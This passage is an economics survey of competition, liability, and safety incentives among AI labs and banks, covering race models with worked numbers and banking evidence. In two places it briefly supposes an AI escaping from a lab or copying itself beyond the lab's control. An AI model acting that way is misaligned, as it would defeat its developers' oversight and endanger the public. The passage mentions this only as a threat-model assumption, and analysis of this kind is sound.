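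Suppose competition for deposits pushes the interest rate up to 5%. The yearly profit from safe investment falls to $30 million, and a 10% chance of losing the future profits costs the bank $27 million. Gambling adds $33 million, so the bank gambles, although neither investment has changed. Hellmann and colleagues prove that once competition is strong enough, every bank in the model gambles. A bank that plans to gamble also expects to earn more on each deposit than a prudent one, so it has more reason to offer a higher rate to attract deposits.

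The usual remedy for gambling by banks is a capital requirement, which makes owners put more of their own money at risk. Hellmann and colleagues point out that this money is costly to raise, so the requirement also lowers future profits. If a bank gives enough weight to the future, the loss of those profits outweighs the effect of the owners' larger stake, and the requirement makes gambling more attractive. They recommend combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates, which protects profits. An expensive rule for AI labs could similarly encourage risk-taking if it reduced their future profits without directly preventing accidents.

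Bank failures can be used to test this theory, but its application to labs is less certain. A lab can have a high franchise value while making a loss, because franchise value depends on the profit its owners expect. However, in the model a failed gamble always closes the bank, whereas a lab might survive a serious accident and keep most of its customers. The model also assumes that a bank whose gamble succeeds returns to the same business as before. A lab that takes a risk in a race for a winner-take-most market might gain a far more valuable business, and its existing franchise would then be a weaker reason for caution.

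### The judgment-proof problem

Courts can add to a company's stake by making it pay for the harm it does to others, but only up to what it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. A $100,000 accident costs him no more than a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even if the plant isn't worth the risk. It may then spend too little on running the plant safely.

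In the basic formula, *B* is now the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. With the numbers used earlier, a firm with less than $10 billion in assets would spend nothing on safety. This agrees with Shavell's more general result that injurers with assets below some level take no care, and that above it care rises with wealth.

How much a company spends on safety also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care. Suppose a lab has $1 trillion in assets, could cause $10 trillion of harm, and must spend $6.9 billion to meet the standard of due care. If it instead spends $4.6 billion and accepts a 0.1% chance of losing all its assets, its total expected cost is $5.6 billion, so it chooses to be negligent. With more than about $3.7 trillion in assets, it would meet the standard,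 even if it still could not pay for the full harm. A negligence rule can therefore reduce underspending on safety, provided that a court can work out what due care is, which is difficult with a new technology.

A lab with a high market value and few physical assets differs from Shavell's utility. It can have a strong incentive to be careful and still be unable to compensate the people it harms. Its market value depends mainly on the profits that investors expect, but victims can collect only from what the lab can sell or borrow against, and even its models may lose much of their value after a disaster. The shareholders, however, lose everything their shares were worth if the company collapses. If an accident would destroy a lab worth $1 trillion, its owners would lose $1 trillion, even if the victims would receive only $50 billion.

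If an accident leaves the business intact, expected profits work more like ordinary assets, because the lab can issue new shares to pay damages. A high share price therefore makes liability more effective for harms up to roughly the value of the company. Liability adds no incentive to prevent harm beyond that value, so a lab worth $1 trillion would spend the same on safety whether the worst accident would cost society $10 trillion or $20 trillion.

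A company can also choose who gets paid first if it fails. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, analyze an entrepreneur who borrows from secured lenders, whom a bankruptcy court pays before accident victims. For a given amount of borrowing, this debt gives the entrepreneur a stronger incentive to take precautions than selling shares to outsiders would. But the entrepreneur borrows more than is good for society, because the debt shields assets from victims. AI labs that finance data centers with secured loans could likewise reduce what victims can collect.

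A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that he would never have had to bear. A government could make insurance compulsory, which in Shavell's model leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe a company's precautions and adjust the premium. If they cannot, a fully insured company takes no care, because it no longer has anything at stake. Insurers may also be unable to cover a catastrophe at an AI lab, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

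Direct safety regulation does not depend on a company's assets, but Shavell notes that its effectiveness is limited by the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules.

### Spreading the cost of safety research

A large company also has more uses for each safety method it discovers. Clancy and Dyèvre, in *Big firms have different incentives*, give the example of a manufacturing process that saves $1 per car, which is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell 10,000 cars and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million. Economists call this cost spreading. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, use it to explain why larger firms do more research and development (R&D) but seem to get less from each dollar. Cost spreading implies that large firms have an advantage in R&D, although many researchers had concluded from this pattern that they had none.

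A safety method resembles the manufacturing process. Once a lab finds a way to stop its model from leaking customers' data, it can use that method on every sale at little extra cost. Suppose an accident costs a lab an amount proportional to its sales, and would cost a lab serving the whole market $1 trillion. By the basic formula, that lab spends $4.6 billion on safety and has a 0.1% chance of an accident. If two equal labs share the market and keep their methods secret, each has $500 billion at stake, spends $3.9 billion and has a 0.2% chance of an accident. Together they spend $7.8 billion, but their combined expected loss is $2 billion, twice that of the single lab, because they duplicate much of the research.

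Concentration can reduce total safety spending while improving protection. The advantage shrinks if labs publish their safety research, because a small lab can then use methods that a larger one paid for.

Evidence on R&D in general offers only limited support for the idea that cost spreading would lead large labs to put a bigger share of their budgets into safety. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, found that larger business units were more likely to do R&D, but among units that did any, size had no effect on R&D as a share of sales. Unit and parent-firm size together explained less than 1% of the variation in that share, while differences between industries explained nearly half.

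Size also weakens the incentive to invent new products, because a successful one may replace what the firm already sells. Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that Google underinvested in the technology behind ChatGPT because chatbots threatened its revenue from search advertising. This reluctance could be useful for safety, since a leading lab gains less from releasing a new model early if most of the buyers already pay for its current one.

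### Quality for the marginal customer

A company with market power may still supply too little of the safety that its own customers want. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, explains that a monopolist decides whether to improve its product by looking at how much more it could charge without losing its marginal customers, those who are barely willing to buy. Other customers may value the improvement much more, but everyone pays the same price, so the price does not reflect that extra value.

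Suppose a lab sells its model to 900 web shops, which would pay up to $10,000 a year, and 100 hospitals, which would pay up to $15,000. It charges everyone $10,000. A safety upgrade would cost the lab $2 million a year and would be worth $1,000 to each shop and $15,000 to each hospital, or $2.4 million in total. If the lab raised its price by more than $1,000, it would lose the shops. The upgrade would therefore bring in only $1 million, so the lab doesn't make it, even though its customers value it at more than it costs. If the marginal customers cared more about safety than the rest, the lab might instead supply too much safety.

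The lab could try to sell the upgrade only to hospitals. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) studies a seller that pays to develop the best version of a digital product and can then make worse versions for free. The seller cannot tell how much each buyer values quality, so it makes the cheap version worse to discourage buyers who value quality highly from choosing it. A monopolist's best version is still below the efficient quality. With the functions used for the paper's graphs, it is about 35% below, and about a fifth of buyers get a degraded version. If the seller can offer only one version, more buyers get the best quality on offer, but that quality is lower.

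Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Dall'Ara and Sartori's model, it lowers the quality of the best version further, although more buyers receive an undegraded product. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2026) extends Spence's analysis to rival firms and finds a separate distortion, because each firm ignores how its price and quality affect its competitors. In one case from Gaudin's 2022 draft, every customer values quality equally, so a monopolist would supply the right quality for the quantity it sells. Competing firms can supply too little quality if rivals account for a larger share of the sales a firm gains or loses when it changes its price than when it changes its quality. If customers switch between labs mainly because of price, more competition could therefore make models cheaper without making them safer.

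These results concern only safety that customers value. Harm to outsiders adds to the shortfall.

### One provider and many competing firms

Tsoy's model of a provider and the competing firms that buy access to its language model brings several of these incentives together. It has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains separately with each firm over the fee for access.
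3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms choose how much to sell, as in the Cournot model.

Tsoy solves the steps in reverse order because the provider and the firms anticipate later steps. Tsoy finds that each firm has a target level of safety and adds just enough training to reach it. The firms add less training when the provider does more, and none once the provider alone exceeds the target.

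The firms' target is above the level that would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. A given reduction in costs is worth more to the firm than to the industry by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of firms and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With *γ* at 0.5, the factor is about 1.33 for two firms and 4 for ten. If *β* is 1, two firms aim for about 15% more safety training than would maximize industry profit, and ten firms aim for twice as much.

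In this example, however, each firm's target is about a third lower with ten firms than with two, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. When Tsoy also counts the benefits to consumers from lower prices and greater output, two firms invest too little and ten invest too much. This calculation leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

The provider has the opposite problem, because it keeps only part of the gain from its safety training. Suppose more training would cost the provider $8 million and would be worth $1.2 million to each of ten agencies, or $12 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider half of the gain, it would earn only $6 million in extra fees, so it does not do the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the $2 million difference, but each negotiates alone.

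The provider can sell the same training to every firm, so its return depends on how many firms there are. If 20 agencies gained $1.2 million each, it would earn $12 million and go ahead. More competition reduces each firm's gain, but Tsoy shows that the provider's total return still rises with the number of firms. Adding firms can lower overall safety when there are few, because each firm's own target falls, but it raises safety when there are many, because the provider's training then sets the level.

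In an appendix, Tsoy considers several providers and argues that if switching is costly for firms, a rival provider would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged. A firm's threat to leave would reduce the provider's total income from the deal but would not change its share of any further improvement. If switching were free, competition would eliminate the income providers receive from firms and drive the providers out of the market. The model therefore gives little reason to expect a change in the number of labs alone to make this kind of safety better or worse, at least while customers are slow to switch. It does not include a race to release first.

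Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. This result assumes that everyone can pay the damages they owe. If a small travel agency would go bankrupt after an accident, Shavell's argument applies, and making a wealthy provider liable would put more money at stake.

The model's approximations hold only if accident costs are small relative to the size of the business. The model also assumes that accidents rise in proportion to use and fall predictably with more training data. A catastrophe might meet none of these conditions, and most of its victims would have no part in the bargaining over fees. The provider's incentive to prevent one would again depend on *B*, the amount its owners would lose.

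## Models of a race for a winner-take-most prize

A lab's existing profits give it less reason to be cautious if the winner of a race will take most of a much larger market. In models of such a race, each company can improve its chance of winning by taking less care, and a disaster at any one company can hurt them all. Researchers disagree about whether more rivals make the race more dangerous and whether fear of a shared disaster slows it down, mostly because their models make different assumptions.

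### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

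In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A company that cares only about profit and would earn almost nothing in second place has an *e* close to 1, even if it isn't hostile to its rivals.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is then worth at most *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety level to

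*s* = *Δ* / *e*

without provoking a challenge. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead, or halving the enmity, cuts it to 40%.

The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The table gives this chance when *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
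| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams have more information. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but going from two teams to five can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

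### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, each of *n* firms has one unit of resources and puts a part *x* into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability *x*. A safe win is worth *V* to the winner, and every firm loses *D* if there is a disaster.

A firm that speeds up a little is more likely to win but also more likely to turn its win into a disaster. When every firm has balanced these two effects and none wants to change its choice,

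*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / ((2*n* − 1)*V* + *nD*)

With *D* = 0 and two firms, the chance of disaster is 33% rather than 100%, because the winner would lose its prize in a disaster. The table shows the results when *V* and *D* are both $100 billion.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected result | Expected result for a firm that quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +$20 billion | $0 |
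| 3 | 25% | $0 | −$20 billion |
| 5 | 29% | −$14 billion | −$27 billion |
| 10 | 31% | −$24 billion | −$31 billion |

With five firms, each expects to lose money, and all would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that quit would still suffer if one of the other four caused a disaster, and it would give up its chance at the prize, so each firm stays in the race.

The example leaves out the value of time, so a firm with no rivals would work extremely slowly and take almost no risk. Real labs pay for chips while they wait, their investors want returns, and users go without any benefits the technology would bring. The example also assumes that the firms are identical, and *D* includes only their own losses.

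### Adding the cost of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race between labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, and labs also lose by waiting because later money is worth less to them. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

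A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added up) by at least

*nr* + *κ*(*n* − 1)*w*

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *w* is the prize's share of the labs' total stakes. The discount rate is multiplied by *n* because one lab's delay reduces only the danger from its own research. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *w* = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize. Labs that agreed on a common pace would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, since delaying together wouldn't change any lab's odds of winning.

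| | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common pace for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a published scenario, not forecasts, and the strength of the contest is set to make three labs race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that the prize drives real labs. It does show that, without the contest, discounting and the danger that each lab imposes on the others would be too weak to explain such a fast race. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains less of the difference between racing and a common pace.

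Delay reduces the danger in this model only because safety knowledge builds up over time. Without that buildup, slowing down would mean more months of exposure, and even labs with a common pace would go at full speed. The common pace maximizes the labs' own value, which excludes what customers would gain from earlier progress and what outsiders would lose in a catastrophe.

### How the number of rivals matters

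*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, as in the worked example. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though the arrival of AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the worked example, the expected result falls to zero at three firms.

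When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises if there are more. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that firms with few rivals can use the extra resources for safety as well as capability. She suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A limit on each lab's compute could therefore raise the risk in a market with two or three labs and lower it in one with ten, but nobody knows the critical number for real labs.

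*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same three researchers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two rivals are typically the worst case, and further rivals make the competition less reckless. The two papers differ in when a firm's recklessness does damage. In the later paper's worked example, a reckless firm causes a disaster only if it wins. With five firms instead of two, cutting corners improves a firm's odds of winning by less, but the firm is also less likely to be the one that causes the disaster, and the second effect is stronger. In Polborn's model, the least restrained technology can ruin everyone whether or not its developer wins, so adding rivals reduces what a firm gains by cutting corners but not the danger it creates.

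Polborn's assumption suits an AI that could escape from a lab during development, while the other assumption suits a danger that comes mainly from the system that comes to dominate the market. But Polborn also assumes that all the technologies become dangerous at the same unknown point, so another firm with the same restraints adds no risk. This makes Polborn's result a weak argument for having many labs, because if each lab can have its own accident, more labs mean more chances for one.

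One firm can sometimes slow the others by committing to caution. Suppose one firm in the two-firm example halves its speed from 0.2 to 0.1, and the other is certain it will stay at that speed. The other firm's best response is to slow to about 0.155, and the chance of disaster drops from 20% to 13%. The cautious firm's expected result rises from $20 billion to $22 billion, and its rival's rises to $38 billion. A rule that held both firms to 0.1 would cut the risk to 10%.

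The commitment has to be credible, because the cautious firm would gain by secretly speeding up again. Rivals may also respond differently when there are more of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one of three labs slows a little, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

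### Releasing first or letting a rival find out

A lab can learn whether its model is safe by releasing it, or by watching what happens to a rival that releases a similar one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods. A firm can release in the first period and learn for certain whether its technology is safe, or it can test during that period and then decide whether to release. Testing catches some unsafe technologies and never flags a safe one. A firm withdraws a product that turns out to be unsafe. The two technologies tend to be safe or unsafe together because labs build them in similar ways. A firm that releases a safe product first has a first-mover advantage, keeping more than half the market if its rival enters later.

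In an invented example, the market is worth $1 billion in each period. There is a 20% chance that both technologies are unsafe, in which case a firm that has the market to itself loses $4.5 billion. A first-period release therefore loses $100 million on average. If both firms release, they share the profit or the loss. Testing is perfect, so the firms' combined expected profit is highest if both wait. The table shows one firm's expected profit over the two periods.

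| First mover's later market share | Both wait | Both release | It releases alone | It waits while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $400 million | $350 million | $340 million | $360 million |
| 60% | $400 million | $350 million | $380 million | $320 million |
| 70% | $400 million | $350 million | $460 million | $240 million |

When the first mover keeps 55%, each firm waits whatever the other does. At 70%, each releases whatever the other does, and both earn less than if they had waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. At 60%, each firm does best by copying its rival, so both may wait, or both may release for fear of missing out. A race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar, because if one is safe the other probably is too, and the firms can then expect to compete for the market later.

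Competition can also make firms wait too long for their own good. Suppose the first mover's share stays at 60%, but the chance that the technologies are unsafe rises to 25% and tests catch only 70% of unsafe technologies. Each firm would expect $188 million if both released and $88 million if both waited. But a firm that releases alone expects only $75 million, while a firm whose rival releases can earn $300 million by waiting to see what happens, so neither releases first.

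Choi and colleagues find that the effect of competition depends on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. At lower risk, competition can cause a race to the bottom. At higher risk, each firm may wait for the other to experiment. At still higher risk, neither firm would release early even if they coordinated, so competition makes no difference. Waiting for each other lowers the firms' profits, but it may benefit everyone else, because those profits leave out most of the harm from a disaster.

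A monopolist avoids both distortions, but its timing matches society's only under a particular liability rule. If a safe release brings the firm a profit of 1 and its customers a further benefit of *C*, and an unsafe one does total harm *D*, the firm should have to pay

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

Suppose a safe release is worth $1 billion to the firm and $3 billion to its customers, and an unsafe one does $40 billion of harm. The firm gets a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay for a quarter of the harm, or $10 billion. If it had to pay the full $40 billion, it would be too cautious. If a disaster were so large that the firm's share of the harm exceeded its assets, even a monopolist would release too early.

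The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more damage. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for an AI that has copied itself beyond the lab's control.

### Ruin that everyone shares

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large potential catastrophe need not frighten every competitor into waiting. In the model, which Tan wrote mainly with the United States and China in mind, AGI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy, and is safe with probability *q*. If it is unsafe, everyone loses *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the prize.

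leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*

follower's payoff = *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − *q*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*q*)

If *q* is 90%, *I* is $10 billion and the follower gets nothing, a competitor prefers to lead once the prize is worth more than about $11 billion. If ruin would cost the competitor $1 trillion, deployment is profitable on average only when the prize exceeds $122 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger loss from ruin widens this region by raising its upper limit, but doesn't make competitors wait longer to deploy.

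Tan's result depends on a competitor choosing only between deploying and letting its rival deploy at the same moment with an equally safe system, so its choice doesn't affect the chance of ruin. If holding back might lead the rival to hold back too, or might give somebody time to make the system safer, *D* matters again. In the two-firm worked example, raising *D* from $100 billion to $1 trillion cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to about 4%. The result applies to the last moments of a race in which a rival is certain to deploy, and it applies less to the years before that.

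Sharing the prize can eliminate the suicide region. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the leader to delay deployment until the benefits to both competitors exceeded the costs to both. The leader could instead post a bond that it would lose by deploying without a safety certificate. The bond would have to be twice *D*. Tan concedes that this is impossible for a global catastrophe, but a smaller bond would still raise the threshold for deploying. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a related proposal, in which firms promise to give away a large part of any enormous profit from AI. A firm would then lose less by coming second. In the two-firm example, halving the prize to $50 billion lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 14%.

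### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. People often describe the AI race this way. If that is right, each side gains by breaking a promise to slow down, even if the other keeps its own. The Choi example is a prisoner's dilemma when the first mover keeps 70% of the market. At 60% it is a coordination game, in which each firm wants to wait if it expects the other to wait.

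In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that higher risk pushes the race toward coordination. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the danger disappears only when both have stopped. If the risk is low compared with the extra profit from advancing, each firm keeps advancing regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a slowdown if every competitor joined it.

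Coordination can still come late or fail. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop before the danger passes a definite limit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two rivals might go as far as 3.5. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, both can also race until disaster, because a firm that stops falls behind before its rival can respond. Learning faster isn't always better, since it can tempt each firm to let the other stop first.

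The outcome also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would like to stop immediately, they always race to disaster if this suspicion is strong enough. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or never.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, challenges the common argument that if we don't build it, they will. Tan describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the first-mover advantage, but objects that the model covers the choice to enter a race and not the choice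 to deploy during one.

The case against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma is strong when competitors agree that the danger is high. It is much weaker if one of them thinks the danger is small, because that competitor gains by racing whatever the others do. In Polborn's model, the competitor most willing to accept risk for the prize determines how reckless everyone can be. The others match it because if they held back, they would lose the contest without making the world safer. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment copied unsafe choices, which also fits a coordination game, although they did not share the risk.

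### Whether safety slows a firm and one winner takes all

Race models usually treat every dollar or chip spent on safety as lost to speed, which is wrong for safety that customers will pay for, as in Tsoy's model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and concludes that fierce competition should produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident. It also finds that labs neglect research into catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Race models therefore apply best to safety work that customers would not pay for.

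More safety work can also speed up capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a rule that makes each of three racing labs raise its safety research from 5% of compute to 25%. The labs respond by taking compute away from customers and increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while a common pace with the same safety effort would bring it down to 4%. The model leaves out income from customers, which would make labs more reluctant to take compute away from them.

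The other common assumption is that second place is worth little. In the same model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and in the Choi example, cutting the first mover's share from 70% to 55% eliminates the race. Nobody has measured the first mover's advantage for AI labs. Choi and colleagues give two reasons to think it is large. User data can improve a model, and customers whose work depends on an AI agent find it hard to switch. But the lead in revenue has already passed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

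A lab's behavior depends on what its leaders believe about the prize, whether or not they are right. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, key decision-makers at the labs appear to think that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's future. If they do think this, they may race hard even if the prize turns out to be an ordinary, contested market.

### The argument for a cautious leader

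Some people in the field think the world would be safer with one careful lab far ahead than with many evenly matched labs. Several models support this view. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader be safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a single firm stops earlier than two rivals might. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two racing labs are less dangerous than three. Tan adds that a leader with reliable proof that its rivals are far behind can take its time.

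A careful firm first has to get ahead, and its entry changes how the others behave. Suppose a third firm joins the two in the worked example and commits to a speed of 0.1, half their original 0.2. The incumbents respond by speeding up to 0.22. The careful firm wins 19% of the time, and the chance of disaster barely falls, from 20% to 19.8%. If the newcomer is only as careful as the incumbents originally were, the chance of disaster rises to 23%. In this example, being somewhat safer than one's rivals does not justify joining the race.

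Every lab can also believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If a lab thinks its own system would be safe with 90% probability and its rival's with 85%, and ruin would cost it $1 trillion, deploying first seems to save it $50 billion in expected losses. Tan calls this saving the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the feared catastrophe, so the labs most worried about disaster may have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have each justified racing this way, though at most one of them can be right that his lab is the safest.

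A lead may not last to the end of the race. Tan expects a competitor to consider deploying an unsafe system early if it sees that its rival is about to win. This makes it hardest for the leader to stay cautious near the end, when caution matters most.

The value of a careful leader therefore depends largely on what happens to the other labs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team succeeds, so only the winner's care matters. In Polborn's model, every competitor goes on to use its own technology, so a careful leader gives no protection against a reckless lab behind it.

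## Evidence from banking

Banking is the industry in which economists have most often tested whether market power makes firms careful. Regulators have kept detailed accounts of American banks since the 1860s, including records of which ones failed. Governments have also changed who may open a bank and where, so researchers can observe how banks respond to competition they did not choose. And a bank's owners can leave part of their losses to depositors or the state, just as an AI lab's owners can leave part of theirs to others.

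Bank failures are a good measure of risk-taking only if banks fail because of their own condition. If most failures came from depositor panics, careful banks would fail about as often as reckless ones. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) find that failing banks typically had rising losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding. Simple figures from banks' public accounts predict failure well. Even before deposit insurance, when runs were common, most banks that failed after a run were already weak.

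### Deregulation and the value of a bank charter

American deposit insurance charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans were. This rewarded risk-taking from the start, yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, and major problems began only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tests whether growing competition had reduced banks' charter values (the banking term for franchise value) and so removed a reason for caution.

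Keeley measures market power with Tobin's *q*, the market value of a bank's equity divided by its book value. A bank with $5 billion of equity on its books and shares worth $7.5 billion has a *q* of 1.5. Investors pay the extra $2.5 billion because they expect unusually high profits. The working-paper version, Keeley (1988), covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2007) summarize Keeley's results in *How Does Competition Impact Bank Risk-Taking?* Deregulation lowered *q*, even after Keeley allowed for economic conditions and differences between banks. Banks with a higher *q* had more capital relative to their assets. They also paid less interest on large certificates of deposit, which insurance did not cover, so depositors apparently thought these banks were less likely to fail.

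The result on capital is partly built into the measures, because Keeley uses market value to calculate both *q* and capital. If the bank's shares fall in value from $7.5 billion to $5 billion while its debt stays at $95 billion, its *q* drops from 1.5 to 1 and its capital ratio from 7.3% to 5%, although the bank has done nothing different. The interest rates are better evidence because they come from depositors with their own money at stake.

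Deregulation matters to the argument because a low *q* can result from risk-taking as well as cause it. Investors value a bank less when its loans have gone bad, so weak banks would have a low *q* even if market power had no effect on how banks behave. Deregulation reduces expected profits for a reason unrelated to any one bank's loans.

But a change in the law can affect risk-taking in ways other than by increasing competition. Cubillas, in *Financial liberalization and bank risk-taking*, uses data on 4,333 banks in 83 countries and finds that liberalization raised risk-taking in both developed and developing countries. In developed countries it did so by strengthening competition, and in developing countries by giving banks more opportunities to take risks.

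Jiménez and colleagues cite research by Jayaratne and Strahan, who found that loan losses in the United States fell sharply after deregulation let banks open branches throughout a state. Branches let a bank spread its loans over more places, so its losses could fall even if its managers became no more careful. *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* (Carlson and Mitchener, 2005) finds that competition from banks with branches also forced weak banks out of the market in the 1920s and 1930s.

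### When market power makes borrowers riskier

Keeley's argument is about the risks a bank chooses. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) describes how borrowers' incentives work in the opposite direction. A bank with market power charges more for loans, and a borrower who owes more interest has more reason to take risks.

Suppose a firm borrows $100,000 and can choose between two projects. One has a 96% chance of returning $120,000, and the other has an 80% chance of returning $122,500. If the project fails, it returns nothing and the firm defaults.

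| Interest rate | Expected profit from the safer project | Expected profit from the riskier project | Firm's chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $13,440 | $13,200 | 4% |
| 9% | $10,560 | $10,800 | 20% |

The firm pays interest only if its project succeeds, so a higher rate reduces its expected profit more on the safer project, which is more likely to succeed. At 9% the firm switches to the riskier project, and the bank's loans become riskier even though the bank has not decided to take more risk.

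Higher interest also gives the bank a cushion, because the borrowers who repay are paying more. If a bank funds all its loans with deposits that cost 2%, it can survive losing 3.8% of its loans entirely when it charges 6%, and 6.4% when it charges 9%. This cushion can save a bank whose borrowers fail separately, but it is useless if they all fail at once.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combine the two effects and show that the relationship between competition and bank failure can be U-shaped. When there are few banks, loan rates are high, and another competitor lowers them, which makes borrowers safer and bank failure less likely. Once there are many banks, margins are already thin, so another competitor makes failure more likely by reducing the income that absorbs loan losses. A study that fits a straight line to data from such a market could find either effect, or none, depending on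 which banks it covers.

### Comparisons between banks and between countries

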